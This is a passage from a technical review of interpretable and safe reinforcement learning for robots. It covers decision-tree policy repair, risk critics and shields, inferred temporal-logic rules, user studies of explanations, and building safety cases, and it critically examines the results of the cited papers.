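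In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) applied tree repair to robot navigation. They trained a network to drive a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot past obstacles and people, then extracted decision trees from it. Each tree chose between six actions using 213 inputs, most of which indicated whether an obstacle occupied a particular cell around the robot at the current step or one of the previous two.

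One fault was that the robot swerved back and forth. A program ran the tree in simulation 20 times, recorded which leaves were active during the swerving, and gave those 11 leaves slower actions. The table shows results for a simulated obstacle layout that none of the policies had been trained on. The path lengths include only successful runs.

| Policy | Runs with a crash | Runs with swerving | Path length |
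|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 100% | 9.9 m |
| Extracted tree | 67% | 95% | 8.2 m |
| Tree with 11 edited leaves | 4% | 6% | 8.3 m |

The edit worked very well, but it mostly fixed problems that the extraction had introduced. The network had never crashed in this test, while the edited tree still crashed in one run out of 25, so an engineer who cared mainly about collisions would have kept the network. Roth and colleagues attribute the crashes to imperfect imitation. They describe the expert as being in control during data collection, so a lack of examples of recovering from mistakes may have contributed.

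The second fault was freezing, where the robot stops in front of a stationary obstacle and never moves again. The program could find this without running the robot, by searching for leaves that combine "stop" with stationary obstacles. It changed the action in 30 of the tree's 621 nodes to turning on the spot, away from the side with more obstacles. Freezing fell from 28% to zero, but Roth and colleagues report no crash rate for this tree.

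A third edit stopped a simulated character from blocking the person it was following. Blocking fell from an average of 0.7% to zero, but the edit changed 381 of 1,559 nodes and lengthened the average path from 9.45 to 17.3. Changing about a quarter of the tree is closer to writing a new policy than to fixing a fault. In all three cases a program found the faulty nodes, so people had to describe the fault precisely enough for the program to search for it, but they did not have to read the tree.

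A year later, *MSVIPER* (Roth, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to cases where the original training data or software is no longer available. It collected the expert's decisions in several settings of increasing difficulty. For indoor obstacle avoidance, this reduced the tree from 2,651 nodes to 411 and raised its reward per step from 0.23 to 0.30, about the same as the network's 0.29. Its programs could edit a tree by moving a threshold or adding and removing nodes, as well as by changing actions. On wheeled robots indoors, edited trees reduced freezing and swerving by up to 95%. On uneven ground outdoors, edits that slowed the robot reduced vibration and swerving by up to 17%.

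Roth and colleagues tested the 2021 edits in simulation but did not verify the edited trees. König and colleagues combine repair with verification, although they retrain the tree. They trace each counterexample back to earlier states, start half of the new training runs from those states, and then verify the tree again. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for the same procedure without counterexamples. The average score fell from 496 to 423, and no proof covered all 200 steps.

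On a second task, where a car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley, 53 of 60 training runs with counterexamples ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 without them. The paper calls these policies safe, but it proves only that the car completes the task by reaching the top of the hill within 200 steps, which does not rule out harm on the way.

### Readable parts around a neural network

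Two other designs keep the network and make something around it readable. *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) starts from a task written in temporal logic. For the delivery robot, the task could be to visit either of two mail rooms and then the office, without entering the office first or ever entering the stairwell. Software converts this formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them.

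The automaton supplies both the reward, which measures how close the robot is to meeting a condition for leaving the current stage, and the limits for a control barrier function, which corrects the network's commands during and after training. In the first stage, the barrier function keeps the robot out of both the office and the stairwell. Once the robot has visited a mail room, only the stairwell remains forbidden. Engineers can add general facts, such as that a gripper cannot be both open and closed, and the software then removes impossible transitions. It can also detect a task that contradicts these facts before training begins.

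Li and colleagues trained two robots in simulation and then ran them on real hardware. One robot arm grilled a sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup, and the second robot served the hot dog. The robots never broke a safety limit during training with the filter on, but when a penalty was used instead, they broke limits at first and gradually improved.

Li and colleagues also used the stages to diagnose problems. By starting 30 test runs in each stage, they found that the arm was slow to learn the grill switch, because it earned a reward only when the switch flipped, and that ketchup was one of the least reliable steps. But the policy itself is a network with four hidden layers, which they say they did not formally verify. The safety guarantee comes from the filter and covers only the gripper's planned path under a simple model of motion, not the rest of the arm. The cooking diagram has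 22 stages and 43 transitions, so the paper's description of its logic as close to plain English seems optimistic, especially given how badly participants in Siu and colleagues' study judged temporal-logic rules.

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, build each constraint into the policy as a separate step. The network proposes an action, and each step then moves the proposal into the region that one constraint allows. A speed limit of 0.4 metres per second could use the function

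$$f(u) = 0.2 + 0.2\tanh(u)$$

which turns any number $u$ into a speed between 0 and 0.4. A proposal of 1 gives 0.35, and a proposal of 2 gives 0.39. Different proposals always lead to different actions, which avoids the action aliasing that safety filters can cause. This also allows the algorithm to calculate the probability of the final action $a_M$ from that of the original proposal $a_0$:

$$\log \pi(a_M \mid s) = \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_m}{\partial a_{m-1}}\right|$$

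Each term in the sum corrects for how much step $m$ stretches or squeezes the range of actions.

Rietz and colleagues tested the design on a simulated point that had to reach goals, avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20%. The battery step pulls the action towards the nearest charging station as the charge falls. The obstacle step comes last because it has priority. Over three training runs, the policy learned as quickly as an unconstrained one and violated almost no constraints at any stage of training. A Lagrangian method violated many constraints early on and took much longer to reach a similar reward.

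An engineer can plot the range of actions after each step to see which constraint changed the robot's behaviour, or to notice that a step still allows a collision. The plot does not show why the network produced its original action. Someone must also write a function for each limit, and so far these functions cover only simple convex shapes such as rectangles and ellipses.

The paper states that the final action satisfies all the constraints whenever they are compatible, but the construction guarantees only the last one applied. For example, if an earlier step requires a speed between 0.3 and 0.5 and the function above then applies the limit of 0.4, it turns 0.3 into 0.26 and 0.5 into 0.29. Every result breaks the earlier constraint, although any speed from 0.3 to 0.4 would satisfy both. An engineer therefore needs to check the final action against every constraint.

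### How large a tree has to be

The main objection to tree policies is that they become too large to read, or too weak to use, on difficult tasks. Part of the excess size comes from training the tree to imitate a neural network. A small tree cannot copy everything the network does, and it may use its few tests on situations it would never reach. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, instead search for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward, and their solver can prove that no better tree of that size exists. With seven tests, the trees came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 small problems. The method needs the probability of every transition between states, which is rarely available for a robot, and the proof covers reward rather than safety.

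Vos and Verwer's later method, described in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), needs no such model. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculates how the probability of each action should change, and fits a new tree to the changed probabilities. They compared this method and VIPER, both limited to 16 leaves, with two kinds of neural policy on 17 tasks. By their count, a tree did better than the networks on four of the tasks.

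The table combines their results with those of Bastani and colleagues and the 2022 navigation study. For the first three tasks, it shows the better tree and the better network. Each task has a different scoring scale.

| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | up to 31 nodes | 494 | 493 |
| Pendulum | up to 31 nodes | −207 | −149 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | up to 31 nodes | 444 | 599 |
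| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Indoor obstacle avoidance | 411 nodes | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Finding and following a person | 1,681 nodes | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Trees can match networks on some tasks, including one kind of robot navigation. On the harder tasks, they earned much less reward or grew to thousands of nodes, and on finding and following a person they did both. The trees in the last four rows were all trained by imitation, so better training would probably shrink some of the larger ones. But even with direct training, swinging a pole up from a hanging position took many more leaves than balancing it. The 2024 paper puts the number of leaves needed for near-optimal performance at 64 in one place and at least 128 in another, compared with 4 for ordinary cart-pole, the balancing task.

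A tree's size affects how easily people can understand the whole policy more than how easily they can explain one decision. The 411-node navigation tree has a depth of 16, so anyone can trace a single action through at most 16 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER always makes the rules behind an action available, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

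The largest tree that people can fully interpret may be smaller than the leaf counts suggest. Vos and Verwer concede that their tree for swinging up the pole, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, may be too large to interpret completely, and they leave its central part unanalysed. Even their summary of the four-leaf cart-pole tree omits detail. Taken literally, its rule is to push towards the side the pole leans to, which would need only two leaves. The other two presumably come from the exact thresholds, which the summary leaves out.

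A readable tree also needs inputs that people can understand. Vos and Verwer excluded tasks based on images because a test on the brightness of one pixel means little to a reader. The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which software had extracted from the picture. A tree for a robot with cameras would need similar software to report where people and obstacles are, and reading or verifying the tree would not reveal that software's mistakes.

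## Explaining risk and blocked actions to people

People who work near a robot are more likely to ask how dangerous the present situation is, or why the robot will not do what they expected, than how its whole policy works, which they rarely need to understand. Neither answer can be read directly from the policy network, because training combines reward and safety into a single preference for some actions over others. When the delivery robot stops in an apparently empty corridor, for example, people cannot tell from its network how much of that choice was due to danger. Several methods therefore estimate risk separately and show it to people as numbers, graphs, trees or rules.

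### Separate estimates of reward and risk

*xSRL* trains two critics after the policy is finished, without changing the policy or looking inside it. One estimates future reward in the usual way, and the other estimates future cost:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c_{t'}\right]$$

Because a run ends at the first breach, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that the robot eventually breaks a limit if it takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards, provided that a breach has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting. Suppose the delivery robot approaches a doorway. Driving on has an expected reward of 55 and a risk of 0.3, while slowing down has an expected reward of 52 and a risk of 0.02. An operator who sees these numbers can tell that slowing down gives up 3 points of expected reward to avoid most of the risk. But the network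 does not use either critic when it chooses an action, so the numbers describe the likely results of the choice and may not explain why the network made it.

These numbers concern single decisions. To describe the whole policy, *xSRL* builds on a graph made by an earlier method called CAPS. The user first supplies plain-language descriptions such as "close to the obstacle". Software then records the robot's behaviour, groups similar states into nodes and labels each node with these descriptions. Arrows show which actions the robot takes at each node and where they lead. *xSRL* adds the average reward and risk estimates to every node. If the robot has a separate safety policy that can take over, the graph also labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in the node where the arrow starts.

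Averaging risk over the states in a node can hide the most dangerous ones. If a node for "near a doorway" contains 98 states with a risk of 0.01 and two with a risk of 0.5, it shows a risk of about 0.02.

The fidelity tests used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They covered the original policy, the same policy in a stress test that pushed it towards bad actions, and three safer versions. Two, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, added a separate safety policy, while SQRL trained one policy for both reward and safety. The errors are normalised root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

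| Agent | Actions the graph predicted correctly | Error in risk | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Original, in the stress test | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5% for the risk estimates, but only AdvExRL meets that figure. For all three safer agents, the graph predicted the wrong action about two-thirds of the time. The risk estimates were also less accurate than the reward estimates in every row, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to explain safety.

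The labels on the arrows were correct 59% of the time for AdvExRL and 95% for RRL-MF. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because RRL-MF's task policy made most of the decisions and labelling every arrow "task decision" would also have scored well. An operator relying on AdvExRL's labels to tell whether the robot had acted for safety would often have been misled.

### Using the risk estimate to repair a policy

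The risk critic can also help engineers repair a policy without retraining it. The procedure in *xSRL* has four steps:

1. Record 500 runs, build the graph, and find the states where the policy chooses actions with an estimated risk above a threshold.
2. Run the robot again in a stress test that concentrates on those states, and compare the new graph with the old one.
3. Add a shield. Whenever the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separately trained safety policy chooses the action instead.
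4. Build another graph to see whether the repair worked and whether new weaknesses have appeared.

When the stress test interfered half the time, it reduced the original agent's safety by about 72%. Safety here is the share of the maximum run length during which the agent acted safely. All three safer agents withstood the test better, and AdvExRL was hardly affected.

This is good evidence that the risk critic found real weaknesses, at least in simulation, but weaker evidence that the explanation made the robot safer. A program can search for states with a high estimated risk without anyone understanding the graph, as programs did for faulty tree nodes in the navigation studies. Unlike a shield computed from a model, this one relies on a learned estimate and has no guarantee.

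The shield and the graph depend on the same critic, so an engineer cannot use the graph as an independent check on the shield. If the critic underestimates the danger of a doorway, the shield will let the robot drive past it at full speed, and the graph will show a low risk there. Recorded collisions would be a better check because they do not depend on the critic.

### Why the shield blocked an action

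A shield computed from a model already contains the risk of every action in every state, at least according to that model. Rieder and colleagues use these risks to sort the states into four categories:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk at or below the chosen threshold, so the shield allows them all.
- **Critical:** some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds the threshold, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield allows only the least risky action.
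- **Unsafe:** the robot has already broken the safety rule.

The explanation consists of three trees. One shows why a state belongs to its category, another shows which actions the shield allows there, and the last shows what could happen after a blocked action.

Their example is a vehicle at position 3 with an object at position 7, so the distance is 4 metres. A person asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

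1. The tree for states shows that the situation is critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. The tree for actions shows that braking is the only action allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres. If it were greater, the vehicle could also have kept its speed.
3. The tree of consequences shows that the vehicle would move to position 5 if it kept its speed. From there it would reach the object within two steps, even if it braked.

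The second and third steps add information that a lookup table leaves out. The second shows what would have to change for the shield to allow the action, and the third describes the accident the shield is preventing. The third is probably the most useful to a person blocked by the delivery robot.

When outcomes are random, the software builds the tree of consequences from the most likely sequences that end in a breach, adding sequences until their total probability exceeds the shield's threshold. In one test, a robot on a frozen lake slipped in 5% of its moves, and the shield blocked any move with more than a 7.5% risk of falling into a hole. For one blocked move, the tree contained sequences with a total probability of 8%, which was enough to justify the block. The full risk could be higher because the tree may leave out less likely accidents. Both the tree and the shield's calculation assume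 that the robot acts as safely as possible after the move in question.

The main results are about size. In the highway tasks, a simulated car had to avoid other vehicles, and in the taxiing tasks, an aircraft had to stay near the centreline. The last column is an average because the software builds a different tree of actions for each group of critical or dangerous states.

| Task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the tree for states | Nodes in a tree for actions |
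|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest task, most of the reduction comes from converting the table of 232,216 entries into a single tree of 555 nodes. Splitting that tree in two reduces it further, to 57 nodes for the states and about 45 for the actions. Averages can again be misleading, since the average of 33 nodes for two lanes with variable speed includes one tree with 81 nodes, while the others are small.

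These sizes also depend on people writing suitable tests for the trees, such as one that compares the car's braking distance with the distance to the vehicle ahead. Rieder and colleagues report that another hand-written test would make the largest tree much smaller but would require more knowledge of the task. The frozen-lake trees grew when holes covered about 20% of the grid instead of 4%, because nearby holes interact. A cluttered corridor would probably need larger trees than an empty one.

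Unlike the graph in *xSRL*, the tree for states is exact, because it puts every state in the same category as the shield does. But if the shield's model leaves out people behind doors, the tree may classify a fast approach to a doorway as safe and give a short, clear reason. The trees also do not explain the policy network, so in a safe state they show that the robot may take any action, but not which one it will take.

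The system builds the tree for actions when somebody asks for it, which took up to 3.6 seconds on average in the largest task. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time, so the method suits questions after an event better than warnings to a driver, though a person standing in front of a stopped delivery robot could easily wait.

The method's main limitation is that nobody has tested it on users. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes has about 29 leaves, and Vos and Verwer thought a tree limited to 32 leaves might be too large to interpret completely. The method therefore seems better suited to explaining one blocked action than to giving an overview of the shield.

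### Rules inferred from behaviour

Shield explanations need a model of the environment. Another approach is to watch the robot and infer which rules it seems to follow. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, do this with a method called TLNet. It collects 500 runs of the trained policy and 500 runs in which the robot acts at random, then searches for a formula that separates them. Every formula has the same basic form:

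$$\mathbf{F}\,[\text{task}] \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,[\text{constraint}]$$

The robot must eventually complete the task and always respect the constraint. Users supply the possible conditions in advance, such as "the robot is touching the obstacle". The software first removes conditions that differ little between the two sets of runs, then trains a network whose weights show how much each remaining condition matters. It repeatedly deletes the smallest weights until a short formula remains.

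In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a moving chaser. In 7 of 10 attempts, TLNet produced the formula "eventually reach the goal, and always avoid hitting the chaser", which is what the designers intended. Across all seven test scenarios, the formulas correctly classified 87% to 99% of the runs as trained or random.

The method can also help when the reward is a poor guide to behaviour. In a capture-the-flag game, Yuasa and colleagues removed the reward for defeating an opponent and trained a new policy. The formula and its weights hardly changed, because the robot still had to stop the opponent to win. Someone reading only the reward might have expected the robot's behaviour to change.

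But a highly accurate formula can still omit the important safety rule. In another task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. TLNet produced the same formula in all ten attempts, which was 99% accurate but left out the rule about keeping the gripper off the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think the recorded runs contained too few contacts with the obstacle. If a robot acting at random rarely hits something, avoiding it does little to distinguish a trained robot from a random one. The method is therefore likely to miss rare hazards.

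The word "always" also needs care. TLNet scores a rule by combining its safety margins $r_t$ over the run:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, e^{-r_t/\sigma}}{\sum_t e^{-r_t/\sigma}}$$

The exponential gives small and negative margins more weight, but the score is still an average. Suppose a run has ten steps, with a margin of 0.5 in nine of them and −0.2 in the other. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the setting in the experiments, the score is about +0.28, so the rule counts as satisfied even though the robot broke it once. A strict version would use the worst margin and give −0.2. An inferred rule such as "always avoid the chaser" may therefore describe a robot that sometimes hits the chaser. An engineer should check the rule with the strict definition before relying on it.

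Yuasa and colleagues judged their formulas by length, agreement between attempts, and how strict the logic was, but did not test whether people understood the formulas. In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants often misjudged whether temporal-logic rules would keep a plan safe, so shortening a formula may not be enough to make it understandable.

### Following a rule step by step

*Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) labels each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at every step. The labels help show what the robot was doing at a particular moment, which a formula summarising many runs does not. The rules can come from an expert or from a method that infers them.

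For example, the delivery robot might have the rule "if a person is within a metre, drive at 0.3 metres per second or less in the next step". In an empty corridor the rule is true only because its condition does not apply, so "inactive" is more informative than "satisfied". When a person comes within a metre, the rule becomes active, and the robot satisfies or violates it depending on its speed in the next step.

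*Pointwise-in-time diagnostics for reinforcement learning during training and runtime* (2024) was the first to apply these statuses to reinforcement learning. During training, they show whether and when a robot completes particular parts of its task, which a graph of total reward may not show. For instance, the delivery robot's reward might rise because it reaches more offices, even though it breaks the rule about people more often. An interactive version also gives users detailed information about the rules at any point in a run.

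This provides a useful safety record. If the sensors and rules are correct, an engineer can find the exact step at which the robot broke a limit. The record does not show why the network chose that action or how likely it is to choose it again, and it cannot show a breach of a rule that nobody wrote down.

### How drivers experienced corrections

People also learn about a safety filter from how it moves the machine. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator. The filter corrected human drivers, so the results show how people react when a filter overrules an action they chose themselves. They may not carry over to people watching a robot with a learned policy.

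The researchers compared two filters, both based on the same learned estimate of safety. The last-resort filter did nothing until the estimated safety margin reached zero, then replaced the driver's commands completely. The smoother filter looked for the smallest correction that satisfied

$$Q(x,u) \ge 0.7\,V(x)$$

Here $V(x)$ is the best safety margin the car can maintain from its current state, and $Q(x,u)$ is the best it can maintain after action $u$. If the current value is 2 metres, the filter requires an action that keeps it at 1.4 metres at least. The filter therefore starts correcting the driver before the last moment. Because both values were learned, neither filter came with a safety guarantee.

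Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their assigned condition, and another five without help. Twenty-nine people drove with each filter and 25 drove with none. People without a filter were also told that they might receive help from an AI, to control for a placebo effect.

The smoother filter intervened 30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was about 40% smaller. Drivers reported feeling more in control with it, and rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying. Compared with unassisted driving, it greatly reduced track departures and the total number of failures. Collisions fell, but not significantly. The two filters did not differ significantly in track departures or collisions. The size and abruptness of corrections seem to have mattered more to these drivers than how often they happened.

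Both filters displayed arrows showing the direction and size of each correction to the steering, throttle and brakes. The arrows are a simple way to convey the difference between the proposed and executed actions in real time. But both filter groups had them, so the experiment cannot show whether the arrows helped. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may change people's behaviour in unintended ways.

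They report no significant improvement in whether the assistance made sense to drivers. Drivers with the last-resort filter rated it as less predictable than unassisted drivers rated their non-existent assistance, but this result is unreliable. The study measured each quality with a positive and a negative statement, which should have produced consistent answers. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was 0.175 for predictability and 0.562 for whether the assistance made sense, both below the common minimum of 0.7.

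Participants may also have come to over-rely on the filters. When the filters were switched off for the final session, both groups that had used them drove slower laps than before and were slightly slower than the unassisted group. The difference was not significant, and ten minutes is a short time to become dependent on a filter. Still, a system can be comfortable to use and prevent accidents without teaching people to manage when it fails.

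### Better predictions or just more confidence?

A practical test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the robot will do, especially when it is about to fail. The study in *xSRL* asked 270 people, in nine groups of 30, to make such predictions. Each group received one kind of explanation for one of the three safer agents: the reward and risk estimates for selected high-risk states, the graph, or both.

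Participants watched videos of the robot succeeding under normal conditions, failing a stress test, and passing the stress test with a safety mechanism. They then answered questions about what the robot would likely do in a high-risk state, why it would do that, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers about unsafe agents | Correct answers about safer agents |
|---|---|---|
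| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped more than the estimates alone, probably because it showed how one situation led to another. Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for unsafe agents. For safer ones it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, or 10 more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. With every kind of explanation, people were worse at answering questions about the unsafe agents, even though correct predictions matter most for those robots.

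A more detailed table probably contains an error that greatly exaggerates the benefit for RRL-MF. It lists accuracy as 40.2% with the graph alone and 78.9% with the estimates added, but the graph's overall average of 73.7% would require about 67.8% instead of 40.2%.

Participants also had to choose the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without, so guessing would be right half the time. "Confident" means a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

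| Safer agent | Estimates only: correct | Confident | Graph only: correct | Confident | Graph with estimates: correct | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 53% | 83% | 63% | 70% | 54% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 72% | 90% | 45% | 90% | 62% |
| SQRL | 77% | 59% | 80% | 43% | 83% | 44% |

Adding the estimates to the graph did not consistently help here either. Across the three agents, 76 of 90 people chose correctly with the graph alone, 73 with both, and 63 with only the estimates.

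Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When people saw only the estimates for AdvExRL, 40% chose the safer agent, but 53% of the ratings were confident. People who saw only the graph for RRL-MF were right 90% of the time, but 45% of their ratings were confident. Averaged over the three agents, the estimates alone produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. The groups were small, and much of this pattern comes from AdvExRL, but it is a reason to be careful about showing operators a few precise-looking numbers.

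The study also had no group that watched the videos without an explanation, so it can compare the three kinds of explanation but cannot show that any of them was better than the videos alone. The videos showed which agent failed, so some people may have chosen the safer agent without using the explanation.

Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, compared three ways of practising how to predict a robot's path. In the experiment, 39 people watched demonstrations of two simulated robots moving around a grid, then practised predicting their paths in new situations. One robot delivered packages and avoided squares that carried a penalty, while the other could save energy by using a skateboard. One group only made predictions, and a second also explained its reasoning. The third saw a wrong path, had to explain the mistake, and then gave the correct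 path. Most of the wrong paths came from common mistakes in earlier studies.

All participants took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 returned for another about a day later. The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The teaching method had no significant effect on correct predictions, on how much reward people's chosen paths lost, or on how well people felt they understood the robot. The groups that explained their reasoning or corrected mistakes improved slightly between the two tests, while the comparison group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not significant, and only 8 of the 13 people in the self-explanation group returned.

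The results do not rule out a modest benefit, because the groups were too small to detect one. People did significantly better on the delivery robot than on the skateboard robot in the first test, probably because the delivery robot's trade-offs were easier to learn. An explanation that works for a simple policy may therefore fail for a more complicated one.

In the pilot sessions, participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If this is common, asking people whether an explanation was helpful will favour explanations that match their expectations. But a safety explanation often needs to contradict those expectations, for example by showing an operator that the robot may fail to slow down at a particular doorway.

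A better test for the delivery robot would use situations that participants have not seen before, including some where a safety filter overrules the policy and others where the filter's model is missing a hazard. One group would receive no explanation. Participants would predict the robot's next action and rate their confidence in each prediction, to show whether they were less confident when they were wrong. None of these studies combined all of these features.

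## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

An operator may only want to know why the delivery robot stopped, but a hospital deciding whether to admit the robot needs grounds for believing that it is safe enough. In many industries, engineers set out these grounds in a *safety case*, also called an assurance case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

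Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it will never drive into a person in this building. An engineer could argue for it through smaller claims:

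| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filter brakes in time for every person it has detected | A proof based on a model of the robot's motion | The model may be wrong |
| The real brakes are as strong as the model assumes | Braking tests on the building's floors | Someone may mop the floor |
| The laser detects everyone within 3 metres | Trials with people standing, sitting and crouching | A trolley may hide a person |

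The argument fails if one of these claims is false or if they leave a gap. For example, none of them covers a person who steps out from behind a door when the robot is already too close to stop. None of the evidence explains the policy, because this argument relies on the filter. Explanations matter more when an argument relies on what the policy has learned.

### Six stages for a simulated vehicle

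AMLAS is a process from the University of York for building a safety case while engineers develop a machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues designed it mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. In their example, a simulated wheeled delivery vehicle must get past an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its load before its energy runs out after 250 steps.

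1. *Safety scoping* turns hazards of the whole system into requirements for the learned part. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. *Safety requirements* translates these into terms that the training team can use. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so they needed no translation, but the engineers flagged the limits on zones and collisions because they compete with reaching the goal.
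3. *Data management* would normally produce datasets. An RL system generates its own data, so this stage produces a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan that the developers cannot see.
4. *Model learning* produces the policy. The reward was for progress towards the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers then ran 1,000 trials with everything placed at random.
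5. *Model verification* gives the policy to an independent team. It ran 500 random trials and 250 that started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 more trials to estimate the probabilities in a simplified Markov model, which a solver then analysed.
6. *Model deployment* tests the policy inside the complete system and logs its errors. The vehicle did not get this far.

Each stage adds part of the argument to the safety case, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure.

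| Test | Reached the goal | Mean steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers' trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Markov model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The policy passed its random trials but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage. The failure shows why a separate team should look for difficult situations, since the policy would probably have passed another thousand random trials.

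These results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. The developers would have needed roughly 626 successes to be 95% confident of meeting the requirement. The 57.6% near the obstacle is also compatible with a true rate of 60%, because it comes from only 250 trials. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but every test reports an average, so even the rows that pass may include missions far above the limit.

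The four sets of results also depend on each other, because they all concern one policy in one simulator, which the example assumes is accurate. If the simulated wheels grip too well, all four sets are wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence in an assurance case without considering this kind of dependence. Imrie and colleagues plan a version with a physical robot.

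Two printed formulas contain mistakes that a reviewer of a real safety case would need to catch. One has the labels for "reached the goal" and "collided" mixed up, so taken literally it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The other subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for entering unsafe zones. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions. Still, a solver will check whatever formula it is given, including a wrong one, and the people in Siu and colleagues' study tended to approve faulty formulas.

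How much the poor result near the obstacle matters depends on how often the vehicle will start there. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their safety arguments on an *operational profile*, a description of how often each situation will arise in use. Suppose a share $p$ of real missions starts near the obstacle and the rest resemble the random trials. The overall success rate is then

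$$60.8\,(1-p) + 57.6\,p = 60.8 - 3.2\,p$$

This falls below 60% when $p$ exceeds a quarter, and the average time in unsafe zones rises above 20 steps when $p$ exceeds about 56%. The same policy could therefore pass at one site and fail at another. A good site average would not make a robot acceptable if it is dangerous in one particular place, so engineers need both figures.

### Where explanations could help

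Imrie and colleagues' example uses no explanation method. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) suggests that explanations can expose weaknesses in the data and the model during development, and that local explanations may matter more during operation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) works through these stages with a network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator.

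An explanation may reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that scores well but always drives in reverse, which could endanger its load. A summary of its usual actions would show this even though its success rate would not, and the engineers could then add a requirement about direction.

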